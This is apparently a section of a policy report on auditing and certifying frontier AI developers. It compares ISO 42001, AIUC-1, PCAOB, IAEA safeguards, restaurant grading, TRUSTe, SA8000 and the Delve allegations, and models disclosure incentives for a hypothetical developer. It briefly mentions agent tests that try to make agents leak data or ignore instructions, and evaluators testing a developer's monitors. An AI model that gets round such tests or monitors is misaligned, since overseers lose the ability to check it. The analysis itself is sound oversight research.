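A certificate for Developer X might read, "ISO/IEC 42001:2023. Development and operation of model M. Valid until 30 June 2030." A reader could look it up in IAF CertSearch, a database of accredited certificates set up by the International Accreditation Forum, to confirm that it is genuine and current. The entry also shows the standard, the scope and the certifier.

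The database does not include the audit report or the faults that the certifier told X to correct. X must also keep a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has adopted and explains why it left others out. X does not have to publish this statement, but customers often ask for it because two companies with identical certificates may have adopted different controls.

Several AI developers have obtained the certificate:

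- Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe;
- Anthropic announced one in January 2025 from the audit firm Schellman for its AI management system, including its processes for testing, monitoring and oversight;
- Microsoft announced one in 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.

A certificate's scope matters because a company can truthfully call itself certified even if the certificate covers only some of its products. A customer who uses an Amazon AI service other than the original four would have to check whether Amazon has since added it to the certificate.

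A certificate can cover M even if nobody outside X has tested M. ISO/IEC 42001 requires X to have a process for assessing risk but does not set a score that M must reach. X could find that M gives usable advice on pathogens, record the finding, accept the risk through its normal procedure and remain certified. The certifier may have looked at a few test records to see whether X follows its process, but a reader cannot learn from the certificate whether all twelve required tests were run on the released version.

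### AI schemes with commercial sponsors

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, launched the standard in 2025 for companies that sell or use such agents. Certification includes technical tests of the agent, such as attempts to make it leak data or ignore its instructions, and AIUC requires new tests while a certificate is valid. The standard is aimed at finished products, so an AIUC-1 certificate for a customer-service agent built on M would not show how X tested M for dangerous capabilities.

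AIUC has mixed incentives. An insurer has good reason to be strict because it loses money when a certified agent causes damage, but it also gains business when more companies pass. AIUC has a stake in the wider debate too. Two of its staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.), which recommends more third-party audits and clearer insurance rules for AI.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association with corporate members, runs a free public registry called STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk). At level 1, a company publishes its own answers to a long questionnaire about its controls. Level 2 requires a third-party assessment, which can build on a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. The alliance extended STAR to AI in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed its AI safety programme when it began in 2023, so companies that might appear in the registry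 have supported the body that runs it.

A level 1 entry in STAR usually gives a reader more detail than an ISO certificate because it contains the company's answers for each control, but nobody outside the company has verified them. A customer may find the answers more useful than a certificate for deciding what to ask, but less useful as evidence.

### The software form that nearly led to published checks

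In 2022, the US government began asking software producers to attest to their own security practices on a signed form, Washington Technology reported at the time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the common version of the form in March 2024. The producer's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signs a statement that the company builds software in secure environments, tracks where components come from and looks for vulnerabilities. The producer also promises to tell its government customers if any of this stops being true. A wilfully false statement may be a federal crime.

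President Biden's Executive Order 14144 of 16 January 2025 set out a plan for testing these statements. Producers would send CISA supporting evidence, and CISA would check a sample of the attestations against it. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results, naming each producer and its software version. The order also encouraged the director to refer failed attestations to the attorney general. The evidence would have stayed with the government.

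President Trump removed these provisions on 6 June 2025 through Executive Order 14306, ending the plan to publish results for named products after less than five months. In January 2026 the White House budget office also withdrew the government-wide requirement to collect the form, although agencies may still ask for it.

Checking a sample takes little work, but it can easily miss a single fault. If an official picked three of X's twelve tests at random, the chance of picking the one that ran on an older version of M would be 25 per cent. To reach 75 per cent, the official would have to check nine. A small sample therefore deters cheating mainly when the penalty is large and the company can't predict which tests the official will choose.

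California uses a related scheme for 24 state bodies that are outside the governor's direct authority. They must certify every year that they follow federal security standards, and have an independent security assessment every two years. The California Department of Technology's *Annual Security Summary Report on Self-Certification Compliance for Independent Entities* shows that by the deadline of 1 February 2026 it had received:

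- 15 self-certifications;
- 11 independent security assessments;
- 12 plans for fixing known problems.

The department names each body and marks which documents it sent, but publishes the security findings only as totals and averages. This shows readers that the attorney general, the secretary of state and the state auditor did not respond, but doesn't reveal to hackers which office still runs outdated software. X could likewise disclose that it filed a security audit without disclosing the weaknesses the audit found.

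The averages are harder to interpret. High-severity findings fell from 10.4 to 6.13 per body in a year, but the median time to fix a problem rose from 448 days to 459. The department wrote that the bodies' methods for identifying risks appeared weak, so some bodies may have reported fewer problems because they did not look thoroughly.

### Audit inspections with a private part

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. It inspects a firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 of these companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures*, its staff choose some audits at random and others because they look risky, and the firm cannot influence the choice. The inspectors then read the auditors' working papers and interview the people who did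 the work.

If the inspectors suspect a deficiency, they send the firm a written comment and consider its reply. The public part of the report, Part I, has three sections:

- Part I.A lists audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed;
- Part I.B covers other breaches of the PCAOB's standards or rules;
- Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the rules on independence, including some that the firm reported itself.

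In Part I.A the PCAOB replaces each client's name with a letter and gives its industry, unless that would identify the client. An investor learns what the audit firm did wrong but usually not which company's accounts were affected. The PCAOB warns that the report is not a "balanced report card". A deficient audit does not mean that the client's accounts were wrong, because the inspectors cannot examine the client's books.

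Criticisms of the firm's quality control, such as weak supervision or training, go into Part II. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, they stay private if the firm addresses them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. Otherwise, the PCAOB publishes them and adds the firm to a list, as PCAOB's *Remediation* explains. Before publication, the firm can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the PCAOB's decision.

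The rule gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but readers of Part I can't tell why Part II is missing. The inspectors may have found nothing to criticize, the firm may have fixed everything, or the 12 months may not be over. Even when the PCAOB publishes a criticism, it is judging the firm's effort and progress on that point, according to its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*.

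The wait is often much longer than 12 months. In an example from PCAOB staff slides, inspectors look at audits of 2024 accounts in the middle of 2025, and the report is dated 31 March 2026. The firm then has until 31 March 2027 to fix its quality control. The PCAOB has historically taken between four months and three years after that deadline to decide whether the firm succeeded. The public could learn of the problem as early as July 2027 or as late as March 2030, which is more than five years after the end of the audited year.

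In February 2025, for example, the PCAOB published a finding from its 2021 inspection that Deloitte's quality control did not give reasonable assurance that staff would follow the firm's independence rules. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues for Fourth Year* reported that inspectors had found the same problem in 2018, 2019 and 2020. Deloitte's own checks, cited in the report, had found that 20 per cent of partners and principals had not reported financial relationships. The firm said it had started a multi-year effort to improve, including new technology to spot conflicts.

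### An improvement that outsiders can't explain

The PCAOB's August 2026 reports showed that the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had fallen from 20 per cent to 8 per cent in a year. EY's rate fell from 28 per cent to 5 per cent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) put the odds that chance explained the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000.

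That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether audits improved, inspections became more lenient, or the regulator chose different audits to inspect. The author suspects that the regulator has become more lenient, because the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms also see a draft of their report and can ask the board to change it. If the board removed findings from a draft, the law would keep the removal secret.

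The post acknowledges that this is speculation, and some improvement was to be expected, since earlier reports had also shown progress. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that BDO, a smaller firm outside the Big Four, went from 18 deficient audits out of 30 to 10 out of 29. Clients can learn more than the public because, according to the post, an audit firm may show their audit committees the findings that were dropped between the draft and the final report. X's board or a large customer could likewise ask which findings were dropped from an AI audit.

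The PCAOB plans to change its reports. Its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said in June that the board currently draws conclusions about a firm's quality control from a "non-statistical sample of audits", according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. He wants inspectors to test the quality-control system more directly. The PCAOB amended its quality-control standard in September 2026, and the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*.

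The staff slides go further, but the PCAOB (2026) stressed in August that its board had not adopted them. The staff would replace the three sections of Part I with a single public section and grade each finding by severity, with "audit failure" the most severe. This would help readers tell serious problems from minor ones, but minor findings and independence problems that a firm discovered itself would no longer appear. The staff would keep the 12-month rule for quality-control criticisms.

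Canada's audit regulator published reports on individual firms for the first time in March 2026 (CPAB, 2026). It also requires firms to share findings about a client with that client's audit committee.

### How nuclear inspectors word a conclusion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to reassure the world about nuclear sites it can't describe publicly. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations with visits, measurements, seals and cameras. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities, according to an IAEA announcement.

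The standard safeguards agreement requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to limit access to staff who need the information. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, receives specific reports and a longer annual report on how the agency carried out its checks. The Board decides what to release from the annual report. In June 2026 the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna supported the "partial release" of the report for 2025.

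The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes a yearly conclusion about each group of states, worded according to how much it could check. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and places. The agency concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" for 75 of them. For 61 others, it could reach that conclusion only about declared material, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

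A conclusion only about declared material may mean that the agency has not finished looking for undeclared material, so it is not an accusation. The European Union told the Board in June 2026 that 63 states were still under evaluation.

An auditor could use the same distinctions for Developer X:

| What the IAEA concludes | What it has been able to check | A similar statement about Developer X |
|---|---|---|
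| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | Declared material, and signs of anything undeclared | "We found no test runs beyond those X reported." |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities | Declared material; the wider search is unfinished or not possible | "The tests that X showed us ran as X described." |
| It is "not able to conclude" that nobody diverted declared material | Too little, because the state denies access | "X withheld its logs, so we can't confirm that the tests ran." |
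| It is "no longer able to draw a safeguards conclusion" | Too little, because an outdated agreement limits its checks | "Our contract did not let us see enough to judge." |

The last wording comes from a 2025 IAEA document explaining the agency's position on certain states that still have an old agreement for small quantities of material. An auditor who could publish only "pass" or "fail" would have to give X a misleading result in three of these four cases.

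### When the inspectors can't get in

Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. In a confidential February 2026 report, the IAEA wrote that it "cannot verify" whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Satellite images showed vehicles near a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, but the IAEA did not treat them as proof. It also said it could not confirm the purpose of activity at two other sites without access.

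By November the agency still did not know where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" more than a year earlier, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported. Inspectors who return have to reconstruct what happened while they were away. An auditor would have the same difficulty if X deleted its test logs, even if X later gave full access to the rest.

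Confidential reports have leaked in this case. News agencies saw the February and November reports almost at once, and the Iran Watch website carries the text of another report from the same year (IAEA, 2026). The confidential reports also did not always contain more than the agency said in public. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group, complained that the agency's latest report contained much less about the location of the uranium than Grossi had told journalists.

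Iran has reasons to fear disclosure. It has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. After the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran suggested that the money might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi wrote to promise that his staff would try to protect confidential information. AI developers similarly fear theft, though Iran has more at stake.

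Refusing access still had consequences for Iran, and these did not require the agency to prove that Iran was building a bomb. The Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026 for "non-compliance", the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

### What Developer X could adopt now

X could use the SOC model almost unchanged. Its auditor would write a detailed report, with every test and exception, for customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and would also sign a short public version. The public version would be more useful to the public than a SOC 3 report if it gave the number of exceptions. Publishing a statement such as "eleven of twelve tests ran on the released version" would not help a thief or a competitor.

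The IAEA's graded wording, the software form's signature by a senior employee, and Biden's plan to publish results for a named version would also work today. To use them, X and its auditor would only have to agree on what X promised and what the auditor could see, even if experts disagreed about how safe M should be.

Other features need adjusting. An ISO certificate's three-year term would outlast most models, and even a PCAOB-style grace period of 12 months could keep a criticism private until X had replaced M. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they remain valid and lapse automatically when those conditions fail. X's attestation could lapse when X retrains M or removes a safeguard. Replacing company names with letters also works poorly in an industry with so few companies. X's auditor could instead use letters for the tests, so that readers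 learn that "Test C", in biology, had a problem without learning what Test C contains.

### What depends on settled standards

PCAOB inspectors compare an audit with detailed auditing standards that every firm must follow. IAEA inspectors know roughly how much material a bomb requires, and the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium. These rules came from long experience and much argument. They let two inspectors who read the same file reach similar conclusions and make results from different firms or states comparable.

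Frontier AI has no equivalent. Experts haven't agreed on which biology score makes a model too dangerous to release, or on how often a developer should repeat the test. An auditor can confirm that X followed its own policy, but a competitor with a weaker policy could earn the same verdict. Without agreed standards, two auditors using a severity scale like the one the PCAOB's staff propose could grade X's one outdated test differently.

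AI auditors also cannot yet reach the equivalent of the IAEA's strongest conclusion. To state that X ran no unreported tests, an auditor would have to rule out serious deception by X. Brundage and colleagues reserve that degree of confidence for the top of their four-step scale, and consider the upper two steps not yet feasible. They recommend the second step as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor at that step would have more access and rely less on the company's word, but would still have to limit the conclusion to the tests that X disclosed.

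Percentages are also comparable only when they are based on a common standard. X's one faulty test in twelve is 8 per cent, the same as the Big Four's latest deficiency rate. But the PCAOB judged 64 audits at each firm by the same rules, whereas X wrote its own list of twelve tests and could lower its rate next year by adding a few easy ones.

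## Do public certificates and grades inform people or mislead them?

Few people will read an audit report on Developer X, even a redacted one. Most will look for a certificate or a grade, and some may notice that X has neither. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) divides the economic theory of such signals into two problems: why sellers don't all reveal their quality voluntarily, and whether certifiers report it accurately.

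### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that companies with private information about their quality have strong reasons to reveal it. Economists call this process "unravelling" because the best companies disclose first and the others follow in order of quality. Hotz and Xiao explain that the argument suggests concern about uninformed consumers is misplaced.

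Suppose there are many AI developers, each with a safety score between 0 and 100, and every score is equally common. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it for free, but cannot fake it. Each wants readers to think as highly of it as possible. When a developer publishes no score, readers assume it has the average score of all the developers that don't publish.

If no developer publishes its score, readers assume each score is 50. A developer with a score of 90 can then improve its reputation by 40 points by publishing, and every other developer above 50 also gains. Once they have all published, only scores from 0 to 50 remain hidden, so readers assume each hidden score is 25.

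| Scores still hidden | What readers assume about a silent developer | Who now gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 50 | Everyone above 50 |
| 0 to 50 | 25 | Everyone above 25 |
| 0 to 25 | 12.5 | Everyone above 12.5 |
| 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | Everyone above 6.25 |

This continues until every developer with a score above 0 has published it. Even a developer with a score of 3 prefers to publish, because readers would otherwise assume its score was 0. The public therefore learns every score without a law requiring publication.

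Now suppose that publishing costs each developer the equivalent of 10 points of reputation, perhaps in auditors' fees and staff time. A developer with a score of *q* ends up with *q* − 10 if it publishes. If all developers below some cut-off *c* stay silent, readers assume that a silent developer has a score of *c*/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

*c* − 10 = *c*/2, so *c* = 20.

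Developers that score above 20 publish, and the fifth that score below 20 stay silent. Readers correctly assume that silent developers score 10 on average. A developer that scores 19 stays silent because publishing would leave it with 9 after the cost of 10. The cut-off in this example is always twice the cost, so a small cost hides only the worst developers, but a cost of 30 also hides a developer that scores 55, and at a cost of 50 nobody publishes.

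### Where the argument fails for AI developers

The argument assumes that readers notice when a result is missing. Few people know that Developer X's policy requires twelve tests, so few will notice if X publishes the results of only eleven. Suppose again that publishing is free, but that half of all readers assume a score of 50 whenever they see none, while the other half assume *c*/2. The cut-off *c* is then the average of 50 and *c*/2, so it is about 33. A third of developers can stay silent and enjoy a better reputation than they deserve.

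Readers must also be able to verify what a developer publishes. If X could announce a score of 90 regardless of its real score, every other developer could too, and readers would go back to assuming 50. State penalties for false statements make lying riskier, but a prosecutor would struggle to disprove a claim such as "we acted on the results."

Some evidence, such as the details of how X guards M's weights, is valuable only while it stays secret. If secrecy is worth 30 points to each developer, the cut-off for disclosure rises to 60, so even an above-average developer may stay silent.

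Developers may not know their own scores, either. Anthropic was wrong about the pressure its training put on its models' reasoning until METR asked for details. Suppose that half of all developers have never run the relevant tests, and readers can't tell which ones. The silent group then includes the untested developers, whose average score is 50, and the tested developers with poor results. The score below which tested developers stay silent rises from 0 to about 41, even though publishing is free. A developer with a bad result can pass for one that never tested, and a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to test. A law that made every developer disclose whether it had run a test, even without the result, would largely stop developers from hiding bad results this way.

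Harbaugh and To cite several studies in which companies often stayed silent about their quality. Silence isn't always a bad sign. *Incomplete Disclosure* examined a scheme in which restaurants could choose whether to reveal their hygiene grades. The better A-grade restaurants tended to stay silent, while the weaker As and the better Bs used their grades to stand out. The paper attributes this to "countersignalling", in which the best restaurants stayed silent to show they had nothing to prove. A famous AI developer might skip a voluntary certificate for the same reason, or because it would fail, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

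### Why a certifier may reveal almost nothing

Developers that can't prove their own claims can pay a certifier to examine them. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, in a class of markets, a profit-maximizing certifier with no competitors would reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and could still keep a large share of the value created.

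To see why, suppose 100 developers have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The certifier sets a pass mark and a fee, and publishes a list of the developers that passed. Readers know the pass mark, so they estimate a certified developer's score as the average of scores above the mark, and an uncertified developer's score as the average of scores below it. A developer will pay up to the difference between these averages to be certified.

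| Pass mark | Developers that pass | Readers' estimate with a certificate | Readers' estimate without one | Highest fee | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 25 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 99 | 50.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 4,950 |

The highest fee is 50 in every row, so the certifier earns more by lowering the pass mark to gain customers. With a pass mark of 1, readers learn only that a certified developer isn't among the very worst. Developers gain almost nothing, because they pay 50 for a reputation of 50.5.

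Publishing exact scores would earn the certifier much less. Its fee would then work like the cost of publishing in the earlier example, deterring every developer with a score below twice the fee. Its most profitable fee would be 25, which would attract the 50 developers with scores above 50 and bring in 1,250, about a quarter of what it earns with a pass mark of 1.

These figures depend on readers expecting every decent developer to have a certificate. If nobody had one, readers would assume every developer scored 50, and a certificate showing only that a developer scored above 1 would raise that estimate by half a point. Frontier AI is probably closer to this situation today, because few people yet think less of a developer that lacks an audit certificate. Certifiers would gain much more power if large customers began to insist on certificates.

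The example also assumes that developers can't change their scores. In Albano and Lizzeri's *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, producers can raise their quality at a cost, and a monopoly certifier gives "noisy signals" of quality, which still contain some information. The reason, according to *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013), is that producers won't invest in quality unless certification reveals something about it. This version fits AI better because safety work is expensive. It suggests that a profit-seeking certifier would issue labels that are vague but still somewhat informative.

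Vague labels are common for ordinary products. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which tests electrical goods, typically keep exact results confidential and publish only the fact that a product passed. It also compares two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, which is mandatory for large appliances, gives the exact energy use and expected cost.

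### What competition and the law can change

Suppose the certifier with a pass mark of 1 charges nearly 50, and a rival offers to publish exact scores for a fee of 5. A developer with a score of 90 would keep 85 after paying the rival, but almost nothing if it stayed with the first certifier. It and other high scorers switch. The average score of the first certifier's remaining customers falls, which gives the next best developers a reason to leave, and unravelling starts again. Lizzeri showed that competition can lead to full disclosure.

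This works only if readers can tell the certifiers apart. If they treat all certificates as equal, developers can choose the easiest one. In the earlier example of California's auditor register, Developer X did something similar when it hired a second auditor with a narrower scope. How auditors are hired also matters, and researchers tested other ways of hiring pollution auditors in an experiment in Gujarat, India.

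A law can instead specify what the certifier must publish. If everyone has to take part, as large developers will in Illinois, the certifier can't profit from hiding the differences between them. But if certification is voluntary, requiring more detail may discourage developers from taking part. In the example, replacing a pass mark of 1 with exact scores at a fee of 25 would cut the number of certified developers from 99 to 50. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) finds that even a regulator that wants as much transparency as possible may prefer a less precise signal, because more sellers then seek certification.

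A rule about the content of audit reports is therefore most useful when the law also requires the audit, as Illinois law does but California's AB 1405 does not.

The meaning of a missing certificate depends on who orders the check. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when sellers buy certificates, a seller without one seems to be hiding low quality, but the absence of a check is no evidence about the seller when buyers order the checks. If a bank paid for its own review of Developer X, for example, the lack of such a review at another developer might mean only that no bank had asked for one.

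### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results as a letter grade in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change was in what customers could see.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants, combining inspection results with confidential sales-tax data. They estimated that grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B.

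Higher scores could mean that kitchens were cleaner or that inspectors had become more generous. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions across California and found that the grade cards had cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. This seemed to show that the grades had made restaurants safer. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61 per cent of the debates that later researchers identified.

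Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reproduced the 20 per cent result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, but concluded that grading had not caused it. They extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and collected the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file by law. These showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s, mainly because of contamination at a single egg ranch. Illness was already falling before grading began.

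Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades, but its salmonella rate fell by 41 per cent in 1998, compared with 20 per cent in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's model on the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades that year. They found a similar effect, even though none of the counties had done so.

Ho and colleagues also found a fault in Jin and Leslie's model, which used other digestive illnesses as a comparison to account for general changes in hospital admissions. Jin and Leslie assumed that food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but food-borne illness was falling there while the others were rising. The model therefore exaggerated the improvement in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimated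 effect was close to zero.

Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a published reply. They confirmed that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but acknowledged that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California. Grades in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, which would hide the grades' effect in that comparison, but Ho and colleagues tested for this and found no significant sign of it.

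The southern comparison is more convincing because it takes the outbreak into account, but it doesn't prove that grades have no effect on health. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues warned that better study designs could miss even a substantial effect, since a few outbreaks account for most admissions. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence still supports the claim that diners responded to the grades. It is unclear whether diners became safer.

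Other research gives reasons to doubt the inspections. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project summarizes its main findings as grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. If two inspectors would give the same kitchen different grades, a customer who chooses an A over a B may not be choosing the cleaner kitchen.

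In the restaurant case, the clearest fault was in the check itself. Some readers also relied too heavily on one health result, but they were mostly officials, not diners. Diners can respond sensibly to a clear warning. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when Yelp, a review site, began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to the others. An explicit alert about poor hygiene cut those intentions by a further 9 per cent and made the restaurants less likely to receive another.

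The problem of inconsistent inspectors probably applies almost fully to AI developers, because auditors agree even less about what a good result looks like. The effect on revenue applies less well, because a diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects their own health, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. A business customer might ignore a poor grade if the model was cheap and capable. Researchers would also find it hard to measure whether AI grades prevent disasters. Los Angeles averaged 213 salmonella admissions a year in the late 1990s, which was still too few for a clear answer, and AI catastrophes should be far rarer.

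Grades can also encourage companies to avoid difficult cases. Ho and colleagues cite a study that concluded that public report cards on heart surgery had made society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. Developer X can similarly avoid difficult tests as long as it writes its own list.

### Websites with privacy seals

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman examined whether the seal should reassure visitors. He checked which of more than 500,000 popular websites had the seal and compared this with their ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads.

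*Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reported that 5.4 per cent of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's ratings, compared with 2.5 per cent of other sites. The difference remained after adjustment for each site's popularity and basic type. A visitor to a certified site would usually have been safe, but anyone who took the seal as a sign of above-average safety would have been wrong.

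Edelman's explanation was adverse selection. A well-known shop doesn't need a seal to attract customers, while a dubious site has a lot to gain from one. If the certifier doesn't check applicants carefully, it will certify dubious sites. He contrasted TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competing seal with stricter requirements.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's study and called its own process rigorous. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website before it was approved. These figures are consistent with Edelman's, because if dubious sites were more likely to apply, TRUSTe could have turned many away, improved the others and still certified a group of sites that was worse than the rest of the web.

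Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so his findings call for some caution. His comparison also judged TRUSTe by a standard other than its own. TRUSTe's standard covered how sites used personal information, so a site could meet it and still send a lot of spam to people who had agreed to receive it. People who took this narrow privacy seal for a general guarantee were therefore partly at fault.

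TRUSTe's checks were also at fault. In 2014, it settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, that it had failed to carry out annual re-checks in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe had less incentive to check strictly because the companies it certified paid its fees.

Adverse selection should be weaker among frontier developers, because they are few and well known, and readers can judge them by more than a certificate. A law that requires audits of every large developer removes the selection altogether. The risk is greater in voluntary schemes, where a developer that has just had an embarrassing incident may want a certificate more than its competitors do. In that case, readers should check what the certificate covers before treating the developer as safer than one without it.

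### A factory certified weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Many died because of barred windows and locked exits. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. RINA, an Italian certification company, had issued it after inspectors from a local partner visited the factory.

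SA8000 covers nine areas, including child labour, pay, and health and safety, so it addressed the danger that killed the workers. TRUSTe's standard, by contrast, didn't cover everything SiteAdvisor measured. The main failure with SA8000 was in the inspection, where either the inspectors missed serious hazards or the factory hid them.

In 2020, a court in Karachi found that the fire was arson and sentenced two men to death. RINA has denied responsibility for the deaths in the fire. No inspector could have been expected to predict arson, but workers need to be able to escape a fire however it starts.

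Incentives probably made the failure more likely. A certificate helped the factory win orders from foreign brands, and factories that seek SA8000 certification pay the certifier. The brands, the certificate's main readers, were thousands of kilometres away. They had good reason to ask for the underlying report, but a certificate let them mark nine subjects as checked at once. The workers knew the building best, but their knowledge did not reach the brands.

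An auditor who visits Developer X on a date agreed in advance could face the same problem, because X could assign extra staff to its monitoring system for the week and remove them afterwards. Surprise requests for logs and private interviews with junior staff would make it harder for X to prepare. A flaw in how X trained M may also be harder to find than a locked fire exit, because even an expert may be unable to see it.

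Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI auditor can spend weeks or months at each one, as a METR researcher did when testing Anthropic's monitors, while a certifier with thousands of factories to visit usually can't. The comparison with Karachi is therefore closest for brief audits that end in a certificate, and much weaker for evaluators with continuing access.

### The allegations against Delve

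The start-up Delve sold AI-powered software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and other proofs of compliance. In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, who claimed to be a former customer, accused it of fraud. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company had produced fake evidence and written auditors' conclusions, which audit firms simply approved. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve had told clients they had complied fully when it had skipped major requirements.

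These remain allegations. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reported that the founders denied supplying fake audits. They said an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard". He offered customers free repeat audits and a new network of auditors. Y Combinator, an investor in Delve, parted ways with it.

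According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, one accusation was that different clients had identical audit reports, which Delve attributed to standard industry templates. Templates could plausibly explain identical descriptions of a common control, but they would be a less plausible explanation for identical auditor's findings, since different companies rarely make exactly the same mistakes. Several clients, including the software company Lovable, announced that they were moving to other providers.

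If the allegations are true, the fault was mainly in the auditing, because the auditors signed conclusions they had not reached themselves. Delve's customers also had a strong incentive not to ask questions, since they wanted a report quickly to win contracts. The SOC 2 standard would not be to blame, because it requires an auditor to examine the evidence independently.

Readers can be at fault whether or not the allegations are true. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, in an article also titled *The Delve Scandal*, warned that companies may accept SOC 2 reports without examining their scope or method, and advised readers to ask how independent the audit was. They also said reports of "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organizations should make readers curious.

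Checking how many of an auditor's reports are clean is much less useful for frontier AI, where an auditor may have only a few clients. Suppose an honest audit has a 20 per cent chance of finding at least one exception. The chance that 100 honest audits would all be clean is about one in five billion, so 100 clean reports from one auditor would be strong evidence that something was wrong. An honest auditor with only six clients would give all of them clean reports about 26 per cent of the time. To judge whether those six reports were genuine, a reader would need to see what the auditor tested or have someone else repeat some of the work.

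## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove a result without showing the data?

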